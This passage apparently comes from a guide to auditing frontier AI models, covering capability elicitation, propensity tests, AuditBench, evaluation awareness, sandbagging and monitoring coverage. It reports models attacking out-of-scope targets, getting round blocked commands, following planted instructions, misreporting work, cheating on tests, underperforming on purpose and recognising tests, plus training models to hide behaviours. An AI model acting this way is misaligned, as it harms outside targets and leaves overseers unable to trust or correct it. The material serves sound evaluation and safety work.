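Cost is a more practical objection. Suppose an auditor runs 71 hacking tasks five times each with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, at an average price of $2 per million. If every run used its full budget, the total would be $35,500, compared with $1,775 under a limit of 2.5 million. But runs stop when they succeed, so if 70% succeeded within the first 2.5 million tokens, the total would be at most about $12,000. The auditor can save more by giving every run a small budget first and continuing only the unfinished ones. Engineers' time will often cost more than the tokens.

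### When the tasks are too short

With better elicitation, auditors sooner find that a model can do everything in a test. AISI's suite of self-contained hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. With that cap, GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it always completed the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

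AISI deliberately keeps the low cap and a simple scaffold for this suite so that scores stay low enough to compare models and follow the trend. It acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. This setup is reasonable for measuring progress, but an auditor shouldn't use a capped score to argue that a model is safe.

METR has the same difficulty with software. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but by its February progress report even this larger set was nearly saturated. Longer tasks are possible. AISI describes MirrorCode, a test from Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model spent up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. But such tasks are expensive to write and run, and it is hard to measure how long people take when each attempt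 lasts a month.

Tasks can also become harder without becoming longer. AISI is adding active defenders, monitoring and real-time responses to its simulated networks, which would test whether a model can avoid detection. Until an auditor has a test that the model fails after serious elicitation, the developer can't support a claim that the model lacks the capability, and should choose safeguards as if the model has it.

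## Testing propensities: what the model tends to do

A developer that can't show that its model lacks a dangerous capability may argue that the model won't use it unless somebody asks. That is a claim about propensity, and testing it requires different methods from testing capability.

An auditor measuring propensity wants to know how often a model would do something, such as steal a password, unprompted in the kind of work people give it. Pushing the model towards its best performance, as auditors do when they measure capability, doesn't show this. If a tester coaxes or trains a model until it steals a password, the tester has learned only that someone can make it do so.

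The results of a propensity test depend heavily on the situations the auditor chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several such tests of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of them run without the released models' safeguards.

| Situation | What counted as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A monitoring model has just refused a command | Retrying the command or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
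| An error or policy message blocks an office task | Looking for another way past | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking puzzle, with a second answer hidden in the software that runs the test | A substantial attack on that software | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions | Any of several harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A message board that contains improper instructions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

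Sol's results range from 5% to 64%, and the name of the behaviour is a poor predictor of the rate. In the office and browser tasks, OpenAI also counted how often a model circumvented a restriction, and Sol did so in 0.4% of runs. A statement such as "Sol circumvents restrictions 64% of the time" is therefore meaningless without a description of the situations tested.

The measured rate also depends on the mix of situations in the test set. Suppose an agent oversteps in 0.1% of routine tasks and 40% of impossible ones. A test set with equal numbers of each would give a rate of about 20%. If only one real task in 1,000 is impossible, the rate in use would be about 0.14%. OpenAI designed many of its tests to provoke misbehaviour and warns readers not to treat the results as rates for ordinary use.

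### Designing the test

The auditor first defines the behaviour as an action that would appear in a log. For an agent that maintains a company's servers, one such action is using a password that nobody gave it for the job.

The auditor then builds a situation where the behaviour is possible and useful but not requested. For example, the auditor asks the agent to repair a failed backup, denies it access to one folder and leaves an administrator's password in an old file nearby. The agent also needs an acceptable way to finish, such as reporting that it lacks permission. Each of OpenAI's office and browser tasks has a safe route to completion, so any harmful outcome is due to the model rather than the task.

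In two of its tests, OpenAI starts each run just after the model has met the obstacle, so every run shows how the model reacts. A run from the beginning might never reach the obstacle.

Next, the auditor varies the pressure and the instructions, one at a time. The backup might be due in an hour or next week, and the instructions might forbid borrowed passwords or not mention them. The auditor also runs a control version in which the agent has every permission it needs, to check whether it can do the repair at all.

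In the office and browser tasks, Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% when OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to stop and ask for approval. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so most of its remaining failures must have a cause other than the lack of this policy. Users get the policy by default, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for them.

For comparisons like these, the auditor needs about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. The runs should also cover many jobs besides the backup repair.

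Graders should record attempts separately from successes. An agent that tries the password and finds it has expired has shown the same propensity as one that gets in. Graders should also note whether the agent disclosed its actions in its final report, because an unreported breach is much harder for the company to correct. Models differ a lot in how honestly they report their work. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that both of Astra's successors were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

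The hardest judgement is whether the agent made a mistake or knowingly broke a rule. Its written reasoning may show that it had noted the rule. Effort is also evidence. In OpenAI's hacking test, extracting the hidden answer took about as much work as solving one of the benchmark's easier puzzles, so no model would do it by accident. If the agent breaks the rule much less often once the rule is impossible to misread, misunderstanding probably explained many of the earlier violations.

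Many cases fall between misunderstanding a rule and knowingly breaking it. OpenAI attributes most of the misaligned behaviour it sees in coding to eagerness to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively. Clearer instructions may be enough to fix a misunderstanding, but a model that understands the rule and breaks it needs more training or tighter containment.

Before trusting these results, the auditor should check that the situation looks real. Common giveaways are an inbox that contains only emails relevant to the temptation, dates that don't match, and a password file with an implausibly obvious name. One way to check is to mix the test transcripts with real ones and see whether a person or another model can tell them apart.

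### Automated auditors

Building such situations by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have models do it. Anthropic's Petri is an open-source tool in which one model probes another and a third grades the result. It works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, such as "See whether the agent uses a password it was not given."
2. The auditor model expands the seed into a long conversation. It plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the target model calls.
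3. The target model responds as it would to a real user.
4. The judge model scores the transcript, for example on how concerning and how bizarre the target's behaviour was.
5. People read the transcripts with the highest scores.

No real system is at risk because the auditor model simulates all the results, and testing a new situation requires only another seed. But the auditor model has to keep an imaginary company or network consistent for the whole run, and any contradiction may reveal the test. The seeds also limit what the tool can find. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so an audit that uses them can easily miss a model that flatters its users.

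The auditor model also adapts to the target's answers, so two targets may face quite different conversations from the same seed. It is therefore best to discover behaviours with an automated auditor, then write a fixed set of situations to measure how often they occur.

### AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test that used Petri to look for one known behaviour. In several real incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked outside targets. AISI wanted to know before release whether Astra would do the same. It gave the model simulated hacking evaluations and recorded whether the model went beyond the permitted targets without being asked. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt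 without them.

Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The GPT-5.5 result is weaker evidence because, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, AISI ran that model on a smaller set of tests.

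Unclear instructions explain part of the result. When AISI told Astra that anything not on the list was out of scope, the behaviour became much less common. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack, and Financial Express reports that it often recognised the scope in its reasoning before it went further.

Astra's requests for permission are harder to interpret. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is better than not asking, and an employee whose manager gave the same reply might also go ahead. A cleaner test would include a version in which the simulated user says no.

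Astra behaved better than Sol in every OpenAI test in the table above, but worse in AISI's simulation. Both results can be correct, because the tests involve different situations. OpenAI cautions that its hacking test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

Skill may also explain part of the difference. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so if two models tried equally often, the more skilled one would score higher. Skill is unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI found that Astra also had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the older models.

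*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although the system card includes them. The criticism is fair, because a reader who saw only OpenAI's own tests would conclude that Astra is safer than Sol in every respect.

AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. AISI still thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because of the real incidents. AISI also used those incidents to decide what to test for. It thinks finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown remains an urgent and open problem.

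### AuditBench

Auditing a model is harder when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated investigator performs in this situation. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and gave the investigator different sets of tools to find them.

The models cover 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers made four models for each behaviour from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by combining two ways of instilling the behaviour with two ways of hiding it.

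To instill a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Their post about the work reports that, when asked directly, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. A second round of training taught the models not to confess. One version used only examples of good concealment. The stronger version also penalised confessions, and it reduced the rates to about 2% for models trained on documents and 1% for those trained on conversations.

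The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write up to 25,000 tokens, after which it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, or 896 runs per configuration. One configuration allowed only ordinary chat, and the other twelve each added one tool:

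- **Black-box tools** change how the investigator samples from the model. It can choose the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's next message, have it continue a plain text without the chat format, or read transcripts from Petri.
- **Scaffolded black-box tools** do more of this work for the investigator. A helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results.
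- **White-box tools** use the model's activations. Some translate them into topics or descriptions in words. Others, called steering, alter them to make the model more forthcoming.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or plain text, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded plain text | 58.0% |
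| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three scaffolded black-box tools did best. The same sampling methods without scaffolding gave no improvement over ordinary chat, so the gain came from the variety of prompts.

White-box tools sometimes helped. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one of these models, chat alone revealed its scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that lists the topics active inside the model raised that to 8 runs, and one that describes the activations in words raised it to 14. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools reached 15.

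On models with the stronger concealment training, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. In the hardest group, which had this training and had learned the behaviour from conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a dangerous future model would resemble, so an auditor shouldn't trust a tool that has only worked on easier models.

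### Finding evidence and using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text sampling without scaffolding, the investigator never used it. Investigators found a group of behaviours in only about 15% of the runs that offered this tool, though the scaffolded version reliably exposed them.

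Tools also distracted investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the hidden behaviour. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, so investigators followed false leads.

Investigators could draw the wrong conclusion even when they saw the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the given tests. A white-box tool showed that topics related to programming problems and their inputs and outputs were active, but the investigators asked generic questions about puzzles. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

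Human auditors may well make the same mistakes when they have a week to read 50 transcripts. It makes sense to write down some hypotheses before opening the tool's output, and to have one person look for explanations while another tests them.

The success rates are generous because the investigator got ten guesses and only one had to be right. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. A stronger investigator with more than 25,000 tokens might make better use of the white-box tools.

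### Whether internal access belongs at the top

AuditBench gives reason to doubt that access to a model's internals provides the best evidence about propensities, although its place in the deepest tier suggests that it does. AuditBench also weakens the argument that extra access can't make an audit less informative. Sheshadri's investigators could still chat with the model, but their budget was limited, and some of them used it on misleading information from the model's internals.

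The AuditBench models learned their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which leaves readable traces inside a model. These behaviours may therefore be easier to detect with white-box tools than behaviours that emerge from ordinary training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, black-box access was not enough for human teams to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

Access to the model also serves different purposes in testing capabilities and propensities. Fine-tuning is one of the best ways to recover a hidden capability, but it changes what the model tends to do, so the auditor would be measuring the propensities of a different model. For propensities, it is sensible to search widely with scaffolded black-box tools first and then use the model's internals to check specific suspicions. An auditor who suspects a bias about regulation can examine one set of topics in the activations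 instead of sorting through thousands.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes propensity results hard to interpret, because a model that suspects a test may behave as it thinks the tester wants. In an early measurement, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the opportunity to blackmail a fictional engineer and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. The model said 65% of the time that it thought it was being tested, according to Scale's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That*.

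That figure is hard to use without knowing how often the model also called real sessions tests. A rate of 60% would mean it could barely tell the two apart, while a rate of 2% would mean it recognised tests quite well.

Scale built its own version of the scenario, and Opus 4 recognised it as a test without being prompted to consider whether it was one. Scale then changed the names of the company and characters, added unrelated emails such as IT tickets, and made the incriminating emails subtler. After a few more revisions, the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, including when it doesn't mention them, and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness.

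Realism is also getting harder to achieve. The UK AI Security Institute placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect metagaming to make a model behave better in tests. OpenAI thinks the difference may depend on what a model infers the test is measuring. For example, a model that infers that a blocked folder is a test of persistence has a reason to look for a way round it. AISI's 29.2% could be too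 high for a similar reason, if Astra inferred that no real target was at risk.

An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming the true rate is always higher. OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even when the rates were wrong.

The auditor can estimate the effect by sorting transcripts according to whether the model mentions a possible test. Suppose the maintenance agent does so in 40% of runs and misuses the password in 2% of those, compared with 12% of the rest. The overall rate of 8% would hide this difference, so the report should give all three figures. But the runs in which the agent mentions a test may also be the ones with the most obvious temptation. For a fairer comparison, the auditor can remove the detail that gave the test away, rerun the same situations and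 see whether the rate changes. With white-box access, the auditor can also try to suppress the model's internal signal that it is in a test.

The most realistic tests reuse real work. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks that employees had given to earlier models. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than Sol, though such misbehaviour was very rare in both. The model has little reason to suspect that these tasks are tests, because they started as real work. But rare opportunities for misbehaviour appear only as often as they do in ordinary work, and internal coding may differ from what customers do. The graders also judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less reliable for monitoring in Astra than in Sol, mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors.

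### When the model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is a propensity that can spoil a capability test, because the auditor may report that the model can't do something it can. According to Financial Express, OpenAI found examples of sandbagging when it tested Astra, but these don't show how common it is.

The crudest form of deliberate underperformance is easy to detect. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get about 25 right, and has only about a one in a thousand chance of getting 12 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. A model that underperforms but still gets a believable score will pass this check.

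A better method is to vary the stakes by giving the model the same 300 questions twice, once with a note that a high score will delay its release and once without. If it scores 48% with the note and 62% without, the gap is about three and a half standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If the scores are equal, the model may be honest, or it may have assumed the same consequences both times.

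Auditors can also look for inconsistent scores, such as when a model fails easy questions but passes hard ones, or does worse than a weaker predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on one set of biology tests, and thezvi wondered whether it was sandbagging. A small drop can easily be noise or a side effect of training, so it is only a reason to check further. The most direct check is the fine-tuning that auditors use to recover hidden abilities. The UK AI Security Institute compared ten detection methods in its auditing game. Given the game's black-box results, an auditor with only a chat window should say that the test can't rule out sandbagging.

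### Evidence from training and internal use

Every test so far places a finished model in situations that an auditor built or copied. In October 2026, METR proposed alignment assessments that would add evidence from the model's training and from the developer's internal use of it.

Apollo Research published a similar scheme the same month. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) focuses on whether models ever try to subvert their developers' means of aligning and controlling them. It argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

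1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Ordinary propensity tests address only the second claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses some of the worst risks, because a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release. Apollo carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face breach did happen during internal testing, so an outside auditor of the final version could not have caught it.

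An auditor checking the claim about training needs the training tasks, the rules for rewarding answers and checkpoints from throughout training. At OpenAI, Apollo will also get records of interventions during training, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. An auditor could run the password test on every checkpoint. If the rate of misuse jumped from 2% to 15% between two checkpoints, the auditor could look at what the model learned in between. OpenAI already tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning to catch such changes.

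Logs of internal use record real work and cover far more situations than an auditor could write. But they support the claim that a model never attempted subversion only if monitoring was nearly complete. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

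An auditor can measure how strong the evidence from a clean log is by planting known examples of misbehaviour in the logs being monitored. Suppose the monitor covers 80% of the traffic and catches 90% of the planted examples there. It would then catch about 72% of real attempts, if they resemble the planted ones and are spread evenly across the traffic. Five independent attempts would almost certainly raise at least one flag, but a single attempt would have about a 28% chance of going unnoticed.

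Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes centering each assessment on verifying or falsifying the developer's claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature. She argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

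Access to training data would help auditors check whether a model does well on a benchmark because it practised on similar situations. OpenAI says that it wrote two of its tests after Astra's training had finished, and that it built no training environments to target the hacking test with the hidden answer. If so, Astra's good results there probably reflect something more general than practice. An auditor with the training data could search it for situations that closely resemble those in the tests, and could write new test situations to replace any that have close matches.

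## Combining the tiers into one finding

An audit may produce a benchmark score, a log of failed attacks, several hundred agent transcripts and a rate of misbehaviour, but the people who commissioned it usually want one answer, such as whether the model is safe to release. The table shows what each kind of test can contribute to that answer. A positive result means the test detected the ability, weakness or behaviour it targeted.

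| Test | A positive result shows | A negative result shows | Commonest false reading | Claim it can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1: benchmarks | The model can answer questions of this kind | It did not answer them with this prompt and these settings | A high score means the model can carry out the whole task | One model is better than another at these questions |
| Tier 2: black-box adversarial tests | This version has a weakness | These testers found no weakness within their budget | No attack exists | The safeguards withstood a stated amount of skilled effort |
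| Tier 3: scaffolded or deeper-access capability tests | The model can do the task with this equipment | It failed with this equipment and budget | The failure marks the model's limit, when it may mark the scaffold's | An attacker with no more than these resources is unlikely to get the task done |
| Propensity tests, at any tier | The model does this unprompted in these situations | It seldom or never did so in these situations | The measured rate applies to ordinary use | The model misbehaves less than a stated share of the time in situations like these |

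An auditor can check a positive result by reading the transcript and running the attempt again. One checked success outweighs any number of failures, so averaging the tiers would be a mistake, as would dismissing a worrying result because the other two are reassuring. Negative results are harder to interpret because a model can fail for many reasons besides lack of ability.

### The inability argument

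The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't do the harm in question. The argument has three steps:

1. An attacker would need the model to do a particular task, such as breaking into a defended network.
2. The model fails at the task even when skilled testers help it as much as they can.
3. Until the next audit, no attacker will get more out of the model than the testers did.

If all three hold, the developer needs no safeguards against that harm. The argument is attractive because a model that can't do the task still can't do it after someone jailbreaks it, or steals it and removes its refusals.

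The first step fails if the attacker has another route. A model that can't carry out an intrusion may still write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password. The auditor should therefore list the plausible routes to the harm and look for a task that all of them require.

The other two steps depend on elicitation. AISI's 32-step network attack showed that a token cap set too low can make a capable model look incapable. A claim that a model can't do something should state the resources it was given, as in "The model did not complete the attack with 100 million tokens, standard hacking tools and light fine-tuning."

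How far the model gets before it fails also matters. If it gets stuck at step 3 of 32 in every run, a somewhat better scaffold probably won't get it to the end. If it reaches step 31, the developer should assume that somebody will soon find a way to get it to finish.

### When the model has the capability

Once a model can do the task, the developer has to argue that people can't get it to do so and that it won't do so on its own. Under companies' safety frameworks, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, the developer applies safeguards, evaluates how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends partly on how it will deploy the model.

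Suppose 1% of the people who try to misuse a model get past its safeguards. If 1,000 people a year try, about ten will succeed. If the developer offers the same model only to a few dozen vetted companies, and one dishonest employee tries, the chance of success is 1%. The safeguards are equally good in both cases, but the developer could reasonably accept the second risk and reject the first.

Evidence about safeguards and evidence about propensities can't replace each other. A filter that stops a fraudster's requests won't stop an agent from using a password without permission while repairing a backup. An agent that never exceeds its permissions on its own may still obey a skilled attacker.

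In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards. Suppose two models each give usable help with 1% of harmful requests when their safeguards are on. With the safeguards off, one helps with 2% and the other with 90%. A report that gave only the 1% figure would make the models look equally safe, although a stolen copy of the second model would be far more dangerous.

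A safety argument that relies on safeguards is also more fragile than one that relies on the model's inability to cause harm. Someone can publish a jailbreak at any time, and the developer is then selling a dangerous model whose safeguards no longer work. The evidence should therefore include how quickly the developer notices a new attack and what it can switch off in response.

### Three negative results

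A hypothetical case shows how much three negative results can prove. Before testing, the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The auditor then tests for this ability at each tier.

Tier 1 is a quiz with a high pass mark. It misses half of the capable models, but 95% of incapable models test negative. At tier 2, specialists try to elicit the ability through the chat window, and they miss it in 40% of capable models. At tier 3, they add tools and fine-tuning, and they miss it in 20%. At both tier 2 and tier 3, 98% of incapable models test negative.

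If the tests fail independently, a capable model gets through all three unnoticed with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. An incapable model tests negative three times with a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.912. After three negatives, the chance that the model is capable is

(0.2 × 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.912) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

Suppose that 10% of capable models underperform in every tier, deliberately or not, and that the miss rates above apply to the rest. The probability of missing a capable model is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136, more than three times as high as before.

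| Negative results so far | Chance of capability if tests fail independently | Chance if 10% of capable models underperform throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Tier 1 | 11.6% | 12.6% |
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| All three tiers | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| All three, plus another test as good as tier 3 | 0.2% | 2.9% |

The two columns are almost the same after the quiz but diverge with later tests, because each new test mostly catches capable models that perform normally and misses those that underperform. After tier 3, nearly three quarters of the capable models the auditor could have missed are underperforming. Even a perfect fourth test of ordinary ability would only lower the 3.6% to about 2.7%.

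A check aimed at the shared cause lowers the 3.6% further than another tier 3 test does. For example, if a method exposes half of the underperforming models and detects nothing else, a negative result lowers the figure to about 2.3%, compared with 2.9% for another tier 3 test that catches 80% of ordinary capable models.

Causes other than deliberate underperformance can also distort the results of all three tiers. The same team may run every tier without knowing about a setting the model needs. The model may refuse in every tier, or every test may assume a method of attack that real attackers wouldn't use. An auditor can reduce these risks by giving one tier to a different team, or by using a different scaffold and different tasks.

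Nobody knows what share of capable models would underperform throughout, so the auditor should try several values. The final estimate is 1.3% if the share is 1%, and about 8% if it is 30%. By comparison, halving tier 3's miss rate in the 10% case only lowers the estimate from 3.6% to 3.1%. Reporting the range would be more honest than reporting 1.1%, which assumes independence, something the auditor can't verify. For a catastrophic harm, even the middle figure of 3.6%, or about one in 28, isn't very reassuring.

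### When results disagree

Suppose the model in the invented case passes the quiz and then fails at both deeper tiers. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that it has the capability is about 17%, only slightly below the 20% the auditor started with. The two failures do little more than offset the quiz result, so an auditor would be wrong to say that the deeper tests had cleared the model.

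Before calculating a combined result, the auditor should check whether the results conflict. If a model refuses every harmful request in the chat window but its helpful-only version completes the attack, the results don't conflict, because the model has the capability and its refusals have held so far. GPT-6 Astra's contrasting propensity results don't conflict either, and their average would not describe the model's behavior in either situation.

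If the results conflict, the auditor compares the model version, settings, scaffold, budget and grading used in each test. Any of these may explain the difference, as the choice of harness did for Astra's puzzle scores. The auditor can then rerun one test under the other's conditions, changing one thing at a time. If a difference remains unexplained, the report should give both results, and the developer should base its safeguards on the more worrying one.

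Disagreements will probably become more common as auditors test larger systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. This is a good idea because a single agreed statement could hide a dispute that readers should know about.

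### High benchmark scores and a trial with novices

The sharpest disagreement so far is between biology benchmarks and a laboratory trial. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, beat the average human baseline on multiple-choice questions about virology troubleshooting. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether o3 and other leading models, chosen partly for their benchmark scores, helped beginners with real laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

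The trial was an uplift study, a type of evaluation that the three tiers don't include. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The first group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

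The main measure was how many participants completed the core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine completions are too few to show that AI was no help. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A split of four and five is a little over twice as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled those odds, so the main result is weak evidence either way. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

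The results looked better for AI on the less demanding measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group completed the step. In an analysis that was devised after the trial and pooled the tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

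Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the benchmark and trial results differ. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Some of the skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells.

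In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better prompts might have helped, but a novice who couldn't spot the mistakes had no reason to try them.

The trial has other limits. Much more capable models have come out since mid-2025. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Specialised tools or more experienced users could change the results. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

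An auditor with both results should report them as answers to different questions. The benchmark supports the claim that o3 could answer troubleshooting questions better than the average expert. The trial makes it unlikely that models of that period increased beginners' success many-fold. Neither shows how much a trained biologist would have gained, so an auditor concerned about trained biologists would need another trial.

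### What the report must state

A reader can judge a finding only if the report describes how the auditor reached it. The entries on the right come from an invented audit of hacking ability.

| Item | Too vague | Useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | "The latest model" | The version's identifier, system prompt and reasoning setting, and whether customers use the same version |
| Access | "Grey-box" | "Log-probabilities and a fine-tuning service, but no weights or activations" |
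| Time | "Several weeks" | "18 working days, counted from the day access worked" |
| Budget | "Extensive testing" | "25 tasks, five attempts at each, up to 50 million tokens per attempt" |
| Safeguards | "Standard settings" | Results with refusals and filters on, and again with both off |
| Elicitation | "State-of-the-art methods" | The tools, scaffold and training used, which tasks the team tuned them on, and how many failures looked avoidable |
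| Uncertainty | "62%" | "62%, with a 95% interval of 56.5% to 67.5%; another reasonable prompt gave 67%" |
| Untested matters | No entry | "No tests in languages other than English, and none with instructions planted in files" |

For benchmarks, the report should also specify the exact subset of questions and the scoring rule, since two scores with the same label may come from different questions and scoring rules. If the auditor found no successful attacks, the report should give the upper bound on the success rate and the kinds of attack to which that bound applies.

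The last row is the easiest to neglect. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors who test a model alone overlook how the parts of a product affect one another. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and the result is a formal company report about momentary stress. Each component may have passed its own test. An auditor who tested only the language model should report that the rest of the product is untested.

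Two existing standards cover parts of the table. STREAM is for benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. It includes a template for reporting results, criteria that outsiders can use to check a report, and preliminary guidance on studies like the trial with novices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each contained useful details that the others lacked.

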